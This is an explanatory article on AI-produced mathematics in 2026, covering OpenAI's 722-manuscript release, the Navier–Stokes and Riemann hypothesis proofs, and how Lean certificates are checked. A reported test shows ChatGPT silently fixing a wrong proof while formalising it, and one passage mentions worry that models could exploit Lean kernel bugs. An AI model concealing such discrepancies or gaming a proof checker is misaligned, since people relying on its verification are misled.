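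Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. That makes about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6 percent of the problems tried. Only 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples, so checking most of the results requires following a general proof.

OpenAI wrote in the repository's introductory README file that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). In August, OpenAI had vouched for everything it released. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results from 719 manuscripts, or about 42 percent; the rest had no complete certificate.

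The manuscripts name no human authors, and OpenAI's announcement does not claim that anyone had read them all. In June, First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half of expert time on each submission of at most twelve pages. At that pace, reading all 722 manuscripts would take about 1,083 working days, even if none were longer than twelve pages. The model needed the equivalent of about 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro for the 372 results.

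The roughly 3,600 problems that the model did not solve also affect how far readers can trust the proofs that OpenAI released. If the model returned a wrong but finished-looking proof for each of them, and OpenAI's checks missed 1 percent, about 36 wrong results would have ended up in the release, nearly all among those without certificates. The true number may be much lower, because models often report that they have found no proof. But outsiders can't estimate it without knowing how OpenAI decided what to publish. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not described its procedure and that its account would never pass peer review.

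### The first corrections

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. A complete Lean proof could not have contained such an error.

Including the fourteen manuscripts that OpenAI had repaired by 10 October, 17 of the 722 have known errors, or 2.4 percent. The true share is probably higher, since hardly anyone can read a long proof in four days. Leech and colleagues add that repairs are normal in research at this level.

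The certificates also needed checking, and by 10 October nobody had confirmed that their formal statements matched the theorems in the manuscripts. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a sceptical paper from later that month, cites evidence that automatic translation from English into Lean is sometimes unreliable. It also calls most of the manuscripts unreadable and says a journal would probably reject them without review.

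Checking a formal statement is still far less work than checking a proof, and the statement of the release's most celebrated result is nine lines long.

### No zeros beyond 7/8

The Riemann zeta function is defined for numbers s greater than 1 by the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the zeta function ζ(s) to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. A zero is a number s at which ζ(s) = 0. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, the zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, a region called the critical strip. The zeros in this strip determine how regularly the primes are spaced. They are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on that line.

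Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region along each edge of the strip, and these regions narrow as the imaginary part grows. A 199-page manuscript in the release proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, no zero in the strip has a real part below 1/8, so the theorem rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. Leech and colleagues quote Calegari, who described it as a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

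By the theorem, the number of primes below x differs from the standard estimate by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For x = 10²⁴, this bound is about 10²¹, or some 5 percent of the roughly 1.8 × 10²² primes below x. The Riemann hypothesis gives a bound of about 10¹².

A referee might need a year or more for 199 pages of this kind, but the result has a Lean certificate. Without its proof, a simplified version of the formal statement would be:

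```lean
theorem no_zeros (s : ℂ) (hs : 7 / 8 < s.re) : riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

This means that the zeta function is not zero at any complex number s whose real part, `s.re`, is greater than 7/8. `riemannZeta` is Mathlib's definition of the function, which many people have used and which OpenAI did not write. The only special case is s = 1, where the zeta function has no finite value, but Mathlib assigns it a non-zero number there, so the statement is still correct. Leech and colleagues see little room for a misleading formal statement, and they link to a separate replication of the check.

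The manuscript's main theorem covers the zeta function, Dirichlet L-functions and Hecke L-functions. Dirichlet L-functions are used to study primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, much as the zeta function is used to study primes in general. A certificate for the zeta function alone does not cover the other two, so an author who uses the wider theorem has to find out which parts OpenAI formalised. *A certified classical-strip comparison for the de Bruijn-Newman constant* (2026) refers readers to OpenAI's note on this, which describes the zeta result as formalised and also discusses the broader statements.

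Other authors soon extended the work. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas but lowers the bound below 7/8, and includes Lean proofs for the zeta function and both of the other families. The stronger bound implies the original one, so these proofs also support the original theorem. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) uses a different number system and obtains a much weaker bound, 599/600. Its author supplied the idea, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

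The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November made the zeta-function part of the theorem a special case of something stronger.

### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

The release also included a 62-page manuscript on a variant of a problem that David Hilbert posed in 1900. Hilbert asked for a procedure to decide whether any given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The manuscript reaches the same conclusion for solutions in rational numbers, or fractions. The two questions differ because an equation such as 2x = 1 has the solution 1/2 but no integer solution.

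One natural approach is to look for an equation that picks out the integers from among the fractions. Suppose there were a polynomial D such that D(t, u, v, …) = 0 has a solution in fractions u, v, … exactly when t is an integer. To find out whether P(x, y) = 0 has an integer solution, one could then ask whether the equations

P(x, y) = 0, D(x, u, v, …) = 0 and D(y, u′, v′, …) = 0

have a common solution in fractions. Adding the squares of the left sides turns these into a single equation. A procedure for fractions would therefore give a procedure for integers, which Matiyasevich ruled out. The trouble was that nobody knew such a polynomial D.

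OpenAI's model found a way around this. According to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the release, the proof assumes that a procedure for fractions exists and uses it to run a series of finite tests. The tests involve an elliptic curve, on which two points can be added to get a third. With a few exceptions, the points on this curve are multiples nP of a single point P, so these multiples can stand in for the integers n.

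Logic alone allows number systems that contain infinitely large "integers", so something other than an ordinary integer might still pass all the tests. The proof rules these out by comparing sizes. The number of digits in the coordinates of nP grows like n², but the equations in the tests allow it to grow only in proportion to n. If B is the size of the largest n involved, then B² ≤ CB for some fixed number C, so B ≤ C. The stand-ins must therefore be ordinary integers.

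This proof depends on two other manuscripts in the release, *Fontaine–Mazur modularity at the prime 2* and one about a class of elliptic curves. *What the Machine Invented* lists the 62-page paper as not formalised and the other two as unverified. A specialist could therefore follow all 62 pages, find no mistake, and still not know whether the theorem is true.

### How doubt spreads through citations

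Suppose that each of the three manuscripts has a 90 percent chance of being right and that the chances are independent. The probability that all three are right is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

If a specialist confirmed the 62-page main paper, the chance that its result is correct would rise only to 81 percent, because either supporting paper could still be wrong. Confirming the two supporting papers instead would raise it to 90 percent, even if nobody had read the main paper.

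Nobody knows whether 90 percent is the right figure, and it is doubtful that errors in the three manuscripts are independent, because the same model wrote them all. The chance that all three are right would be 90 percent if the model made mistakes in all of them or none, and 70 percent if it never made mistakes in more than one. The assumption of independence therefore matters less here than the figure for each paper, but it matters more in long chains. If seven papers are each 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that all are right is about 48 percent with independent errors, but it could be anywhere from 30 to 90 percent without that assumption.

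These are the chances that the whole proof is right, not that the theorem is true.

When several papers depend on the same result, an error in that result can undermine all of them, as happened with the three withdrawn manuscripts. Checking some papers is therefore much more useful than checking others. According to Leech and colleagues, four other manuscripts in the release cite the 7/8 theorem, so its certificate makes them easier to trust, at least where they use only the part that Lean has checked.

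The model sometimes proved a result separately even when it could have derived it from another. One group of manuscripts proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time. Researchers already knew that if the conjecture was true, it had to be extremely hard to improve on the best known approximation method for Max-Cut, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sets so that as many links as possible run between them. According to Fortnow's catalogue, the release includes a Lean formalisation for this group and a separate proof of the Max-Cut result that uses established theorems instead of the conjecture. If two independent proofs of a theorem each have a 90 percent chance of being right, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one is.

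### Papers that build on the release

Other mathematicians began to build on the Hilbert result within weeks. In October, Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, assumed the result and showed that no procedure can decide whether an equation has a rational solution, even for equations with only 38 unknowns. *On Hilbert's tenth problem over quadratic fields* (2026) opens by stating that OpenAI proved the result for the rationals, then studies number systems that also include square roots such as √2.

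An author who writes that OpenAI proved a theorem may have studied all three manuscripts or may be relying on the announcement, and readers often can't tell which. If a new paper needs the Hilbert theorem and is itself 90 percent likely to be right, the chance that the new paper and all three manuscripts are right falls to about 66 percent. Someone who reads only the new paper would miss most of this risk. *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields* (2026) at least lists all three manuscripts in its bibliography, so readers can trace them.

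Cetin Hakimoglu-Brown was more cautious with the 7/8 theorem in *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026). The constant Λ is at most 0 exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true, and the best upper bound that didn't rely on OpenAI's work was 0.2. The 7/8 theorem alone gives only Λ ≤ 0.28125, but Hakimoglu-Brown combined it with further calculations to reach 0.13963. Hakimoglu-Brown had examined neither OpenAI's proof nor its Lean files, so the paper claims only that if no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8, then Λ ≤ 0.13963. An error in OpenAI's manuscript would not make this claim false.

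The proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon made the new bound obsolete, but other authors could take the same precaution with any unread proof by adding one clause to their theorem.

Another way to reduce the risk is to find a different proof. *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Hilbert proof depends on two other preprints. The paper instead assumes three conjectures, including the abc conjecture, and constructs an equation that picks out the integers, like D above. The result is still conditional, but the conjectures are well known and the paper states them openly.

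In November, *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (Sun, 2026) gave such an equation without assuming any of these conjectures. It also noted that two properties of the elliptic curve it uses have an independent proof, which could replace OpenAI's argument for them if that argument turned out to be wrong. More independent proofs of this kind would gradually make the Hilbert theorem depend less on manuscripts that nobody has vouched for.

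### From wonder to anger

The release astonished many mathematicians. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating'* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich, the chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, as saying that the zeta-function proof would be "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked" if a human had produced it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered the same result "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. Xiaolei Wu looked through the group theory section and found almost all the field's major open problems there.

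Others considered what would happen to mathematicians. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would no longer have a reason to spend years learning the craft. Nicholas Williams expected the papers to take a long time to digest and felt sad for those who like solving problems.

Henry Wilton was angry about the release and said that if OpenAI wanted to destroy the mathematical community, this was "a great way" to do it. He cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, and he expected that checking and understanding their proofs would take months. From a quick look, he thought the quality of the writing varied wildly. He objected that the papers had no named authors, that OpenAI had not submitted them to journals, and that it had not said how it chose the problems or how often the model failed. The complaint about failures is only partly fair, because OpenAI did give the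 approximate number of problems it had tried.

The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, writing in a statement that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, compared this objection to asking the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. He wanted researchers to press AI companies to behave better, but he thought the ideas in the papers could lead to all sorts of new work once people understood them.

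The comparison with Ramanujan is fair in that nobody needs permission to prove a theorem. But G. H. Hardy could reply to Ramanujan's letter with questions, whereas the October manuscripts arrived all at once without named authors, and over half had no complete certificate. Wilton could welcome the theorems and still object to having to check which were true.

OpenAI said it published the manuscripts to advance human knowledge and help mathematicians make further progress. It also said that testing its models on mathematics helped it develop better tools for scientists. Its decision drew on recommendations from its advisers. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs and improve the citations and explanations in future releases.

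OpenAI could have held back the manuscripts that lacked certificates until it had formalised them. That would have saved readers much of the checking and probably prevented the three withdrawals. But it would have left people working, perhaps for months, on problems that OpenAI believed it had already solved. OpenAI could have reduced that harm by announcing the unverified results as claims and posting the proofs later.

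OpenAI has also promised to pay for workshops, conferences and special programmes where mathematicians can study AI-generated mathematics. These events will concentrate on major results, so authors who need less famous results will probably have to check them at their own expense.

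## The Navier–Stokes proof: what a machine check covers

Even a complete Lean proof may leave the accompanying paper unchecked. On 8 September 2026, four weeks before it released the 722 manuscripts, OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. It posted a 166-page paper with a Lean proof. In October, three researchers showed that the Lean proof departs from the paper's argument in at least two places.

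### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's laws of motion to a fluid. Lei and Ren (2026), in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, write them as

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f,  ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The term Δu represents friction within the fluid, which evens out differences in velocity. The term (u · ∇)u represents the fluid carrying its own motion along, which can sharpen those differences. The second equation means the fluid cannot be compressed. The open question was whether a flow that starts smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up.

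According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents working for OpenAI found a solution that blows up. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth force sets it moving, and at time 1 the speed becomes infinite at one point. The total energy stays finite because the fast-moving region shrinks. Ignoring small corrections, when the time left is λ², the speed near that point is about 1/λ, in a region about λ wide in each direction. Energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so this region contains about

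λ³ × (1/λ)² = λ.

When λ is 1/100, the speed is about 100, but the energy in the region is only about 1/100.

Anyone can write down a velocity that becomes infinite and define f as the force the first equation requires. Normally that force becomes infinite too, so the hard part was keeping it smooth. OpenAI's proof starts from a swirling flow that would need an infinite force, then adds rapid oscillations that make up for the part a smooth force cannot supply.

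The result settles one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million problems. An essay by an anonymous Belgian researcher, *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), explains that two of the four alternatives in the official problem allow an outside force, and that OpenAI's result matches those two.

*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett, 2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI, after hearing of his progress with Levent Alpöge, adopted the method the two were using. OpenAI denied using their work. Both sides' methods go back to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

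The Lean proof was also remarkably quick to produce, taking OpenAI 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, starts from an old rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes forty hours, and supposes that a page of research takes twenty times as long. At that rate, 166 pages would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years of full-time work.

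### Where the Lean proof and the paper differ

OpenAI describes its Lean files as formalisations of "the results presented in" the paper. That wording covers the theorems but not necessarily the arguments for them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that an AI model that has to produce a Lean proof of a given theorem can use the prose proof as a guide, but Lean accepts any valid proof. If a step in the prose is wrong, the model may repair it or prove the theorem another way, and the user may never learn of the error.

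They tested this by giving ChatGPT a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)², which is not negative in that range. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the file might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

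Bastounis and colleagues examined two intermediate estimates in the Navier–Stokes paper. The first is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation N that differentiates a periodic function of two variables in a fixed direction. Undoing this operation turns a function F into N⁻¹F. The lemma controls the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem requires m + 5 derivatives, so it proves less.

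The paper's version of this estimate is short enough to check by hand. Split F into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂), and let |k| be the size of the pair. Ignoring constant factors, the coefficient of each wave is at most |k|^−(m+4) if F has m + 4 bounded derivatives. Undoing N multiplies it by at most |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by at most |k|^m. The result is at most

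|k|^−(m+4) × |k| × |k|^m = |k|⁻³.

About n pairs have a size close to n, so the sum over all the waves is at most a constant multiple of the sum of n × n⁻³ = 1/n², which is finite. The Lean proof combines two more general estimates and loses a derivative, but the resulting weaker estimate is still enough to prove the final theorem.

The second mismatch is more substantial and occurs in a step towards showing that two solutions of the same fluid problem must be equal. Both the paper and the Lean proof need an upper bound on a quantity involving the difference between the two solutions' pressures. The paper uses a published theorem about the Riesz transforms, a family of operators on functions. An author cannot simply cite a publication in Lean, and the Lean proof instead uses an easier fact about the same operators, followed by different inequalities. Its final bound has an extra term, which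 depends on how sharply the difference in velocity varies from place to place. Bastounis and colleagues call the two bounds hard to compare.

They do not claim that either estimate in the paper is wrong. They found comparing the two texts by hand very slow, and used ChatGPT to help look for discrepancies. Their two examples are enough to show that the certificate does not cover every line of the paper, but not to establish how much of the 166 pages the Lean proof does follow. Nobody seems to have published a reply.

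A mathematician who needs only the theorem can rely on the Lean proof. Anyone who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere has to check it first, and so does a student who wants to learn the method. OpenAI could reduce this problem by proving every numbered lemma in Lean exactly as the paper states it. Readers could then rely on the lemmas, though some of the paper's own proofs of them might still contain errors.

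Two specialists, Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University, have also studied the argument in prose. They explained the construction in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026). On 27 November they followed these with a self-contained proof of more than 110 pages, which keeps two of OpenAI's main ideas but replaces an infinite series of corrections with a finite construction. They worked through the strategy closely enough to rebuild it, but their proof is not a line-by-line check of OpenAI's paper. They used AI tools to draft and polish Part I, so their own text needs careful readers too.

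### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November Kevin Buzzard published four questions on Xena for anyone who hears that Lean has checked a proof, particularly one that an AI model wrote. The Lean and Mathlib communities soon used them to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In short form, they are:

1. Does the formal statement say what the theorem in the paper says?
2. Does the code compile?
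3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

None of the four questions covers whether the Lean proof follows the proof in the paper, so all four answers can be yes even if the paper's proof is wrong.

**The statement.** Buzzard illustrates the first question with a formal version of Fermat's last theorem, which says that no two positive whole numbers raised to the same power n, with n at least 3, add up to another nth power. A slightly adapted version is:

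```lean
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right, because the natural numbers ℕ in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. To repair it, the author has to add the condition that x and y are greater than 0.

This mistake does little damage because it makes the statement false, so nobody can prove it and the author will eventually wonder why. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, as in the formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem that allowed the region containing the fluid to be empty.

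Buzzard counted about 290 results in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them the code neither stated nor proved the main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. By Buzzard's count, only about 250 results had code that at least stated the main theorem, fewer than the 300 formalised main results that Signal Desk reported.

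Someone who already knows the mathematics needs little training to check a formal statement. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes taking a course with about ten hours of classes, which was later enough to check with confidence that AI-written Lean versions of Taylor's own papers were right. A non-specialist author would have to learn the mathematics as well as Lean.

A short formal statement may depend on thousands of lines of definitions. By November the company Axiom had announced a Lean proof of the entire classification of finite simple groups. If its formal statement is right, nobody has to trust the thousands of journal pages of the original proof. But the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups, most of which are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions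 of those groups carefully. He thought the best evidence for them was that Axiom's code proves the theorem. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, which would make the theorem false.

Default values can also change what a definition means. Bastounis and colleagues consider the smallest natural number n for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. None exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A Lean file can therefore define r as 1/(n + 1), which equals 1, and prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts the proof, although the number r in the original text does not exist.

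Bastounis and colleagues use a family of such examples to prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. A person can still compare one particular paper with its Lean files, but leaving that comparison to AI models is risky for now. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 textbooks into Lean. It had relied mainly on AI models to judge whether the translations were faithful. Meta counted 56 percent of the target statements in one book as formalised, but Jack McCarthy looked through them and found none without a fatal error.

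Compiling a Lean project means having Lean process all its files from the beginning. Until someone other than the author has done this, readers have only the author's word that the proof passes. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from the rest of his computer, since AI-written code could in principle delete his files.

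**The exact theorem and its axioms.** A project may state the problem correctly but contain a valid proof of something that only looks like it. For example, the project's files might give a familiar symbol an unusual meaning. The remedy in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is to write the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib and have a program confirm that the project proves exactly this statement.

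The reader also has to know which axioms the proof uses, since an author who added blow-up as an axiom could prove blow-up in one line. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom behind a theorem. Three standard ones are normal:

- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets users treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
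- `Classical.choice` provides an element of any collection that is not empty.

Any other axiom needs an explanation. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof built to demonstrate a fault in Lean. Its list of axioms had a fourth entry, which meant the result also depended on Lean's compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

The kernel, the program that checks the proof, can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found a number of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, because AI models had become very good at looking for them. Some users worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, but Breitner had not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run the finished proof through several independently written checkers, since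 the same false proof is unlikely to pass them all.

Mistakes in what people say about a proof seem to be more common than mistakes in the kernel. After Buzzard's post, the owners of a small website asked similar questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports that six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. The new version also changed the list of axioms for eight theorems, although nobody had edited the proofs. Anyone who repeats a check therefore needs to know which version of Lean the original check used.

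### The case without an outside force

Many experts regarded the outside force as a loophole in the Clay problem. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the case where a smooth flow blows up without an outside force. The paper came with about 600,000 lines of Lean in some 2,270 files, according to *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026).

OpenAI's Lean proof establishes the theorem, though it does not confirm the whole paper. Buckmaster and Alpöge's Lean proof establishes blow-up only if a certain flow pattern, or profile, exists. Lei and Ren describe the profile as discretely self-similar, which means that the flow repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales as the blow-up approaches. The evidence that the profile exists is a numerical calculation, which Buckmaster and Alpöge did not publish with the paper.

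A numerical calculation can prove that something exists even if it finds only an approximation. For example, 1.41² = 1.9881 is less than 2 and 1.42² = 2.0164 is more than 2, so some number between 1.41 and 1.42 has a square of exactly 2. For harder problems, mathematicians use interval arithmetic, in which the computer keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a check of this kind for their profile, but they did not release it either.

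Without these files, readers could confirm at most a conditional theorem, which in outline would be:

```lean
theorem blowup (h : ∃ q, IsProfile q) : NavierStokesBlowup
```

The part in brackets is the assumption that a suitable profile q exists. Fukui's theorem about magic squares has the same form, except that Fukui knows of no proof of the assumed claim. A hypothesis like this does not appear when Lean lists the axioms, because it is part of the theorem's statement. A reader who checked the axioms and ran six kernels would miss the gap unless they also asked Buzzard's first question.

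His second question was also unsettled at release. According to a note with the files, the authors made a last change on 20 November and did not rebuild the package afterwards.

Buckmaster wrote that they "couldn't risk waiting" and that the paper was "unpolished and heavily LLM-assisted". In September he had held back another result because its Lean check was unfinished. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) described how mathematicians were starting at the time to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up so that others could follow it.

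The November paper replaces the profile with a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the profile's file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, but once the file is public, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the file has not changed since the hash was published. On 21 November the profile was still unpublished, with a promise that it would appear soon. Six days later, Lei and Ren still listed the result as one that Alpöge and Buckmaster "announce". To finish the check, a reader needs the profile and the interval calculation, and must confirm that they prove exactly what the Lean theorem assumes.

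## The Riemann hypothesis: proved without a readable paper

Levent Alpöge released a complete proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster posted their unfinished Navier–Stokes package. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of Lean, but no paper. Other people confirmed within about a day that the proof is correct, but almost nobody understands it.

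Alpöge wrote in the note that he had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the argument. According to Fukui, Alpöge also thought it inappropriate to post an enormous unreadable document. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At the pace of First Proof's referees in June, one person would need more than a century to read them.

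The result came from months of expert-guided work by Alpöge with Claude, not from a single prompt. Torres cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this work with OpenAI's October release. But Claude went beyond what Alpöge knew, and he released the result before he had learned enough to follow it. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) lists three results announced that day, from most to least "digested". A blow-up result for fluids without friction, which had both a readable proof and a Lean version, came first, and the Riemann hypothesis came last.

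### The argument in outline

The proof turns a question about zeros into a question about primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), an illustrated guide that appeared soon after the release, describes an argument about the quantity

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where the sum runs over whole numbers n up to y, and γ is about 0.577. At y = 4 the three parts are about 1.06, −5.55 and 6.31, which leaves 1.82. The parts continue to cancel almost completely as y grows, and the zeros of the zeta function determine how large the remainder can get.

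A zero with real part β adds to G a wave whose height grows like y^β. If all the zeros in the critical strip have real part 1/2, every wave grows like √y. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like y^0.6, and its crests would eventually rise above y^0.55. Showing that G stays below y^0.55 over a stretch long enough to contain a crest would therefore rule out such a zero. The proof gives upper bounds of this kind on stretches from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. Because many waves can overlap, the real argument uses combinations of such sums and is more delicate than this sketch. Once it has excluded zeros with real part greater than 1/2, symmetry excludes those with real part less than 1/2.

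The hard part is proving the upper bound. Alpöge modeled this part on the method Sergei Stepanov used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for certain equations over finite number systems. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that vanishes many times at each one. A polynomial of degree D that vanishes m times at each of N points must satisfy Nm ≤ D. If the degree is 1,000 and the polynomial vanishes ten times at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions.

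Vanishing ten times at the same point has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Claude substituted a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, it proposed a chain of about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is 1,000,000. Alpöge said this choice would astonish other mathematicians the most. The proof needs a great deal of other theory to control the chain. Torres, citing Kakaes's report, quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio describing the proof as drawing on most of the number theory of the last fifty years.

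### What the formal statement says

Nobody had to understand any of this to check the proof, but somebody did have to understand the statement. Alpöge proved the version of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Rewritten as a theorem, without its proof, it is:

```lean
theorem RH (s : ℂ) (isZero : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (nontrivial : ∀ n : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (n + 1))
    (notOne : s ≠ 1) : s.re = 1 / 2
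```

If the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither one of the well-understood zeros −2, −4, −6, … nor the number 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The condition s ≠ 1 excludes the point where Mathlib has to give the zeta function an artificial value. According to Fukui, Kevin Buzzard and the number theorist Jordan Ellenberg noticed that an early version of the statement depended on this value, which nobody had chosen deliberately. If it had been 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero whose real part is not 1/2. The formal Riemann hypothesis would then have been false, and anyone could have "disproved" it in a few lines. The value turned out to be about −0.98, and the current statement excludes the point anyway. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this work in a journal sixteen months before Alpöge's release. Fukui calls the people who wrote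 and vetted these definitions the effective referees of the theorem.

The release also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to Dirichlet L-functions. Here the formal statements are the release's own, so they needed a new reader. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tests them by removing one condition at a time to see what goes wrong. The statements cover zeros whose real part is strictly greater than 0 and less than 1, and "strictly" matters. One Dirichlet L-function is the zeta function without its even terms:

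1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + … = (1 − 1/2ˢ) ζ(s).

The first factor is zero when 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 2πi/log 2 (about 9.06i), among other places. That number has real part 0, so a statement that also covered real part 0 would be false.

### The checks of 20 and 21 November

Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled the files and ran most of the checks on the day of the release. Fukui points out that Sutherland is also editor-in-chief of a number theory journal. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded when each one finished:

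| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| About 18:17 | Run every file through Lean's kernel again | No rejections |
| 19:05 | Check the whole proof with nanoda, an independent kernel | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | Check the whole proof with con-leche, another independent kernel | Accepted in about three minutes |
| 21:19 | Compare the five main theorems with a separate file of statements | All five match |
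| About 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean, a third independent kernel | Accepted, five files only after he raised a limit on computing steps |

The five theorems used only the three standard axioms. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files in his build byte for byte with the official copies, because an altered copy could have given `riemannZeta` a different meaning while the statement looked the same.

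Two checks were still running when he updated the page that evening. Older versions of two checkers had returned no verdict because they could not handle one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of one of them accepted the proof.

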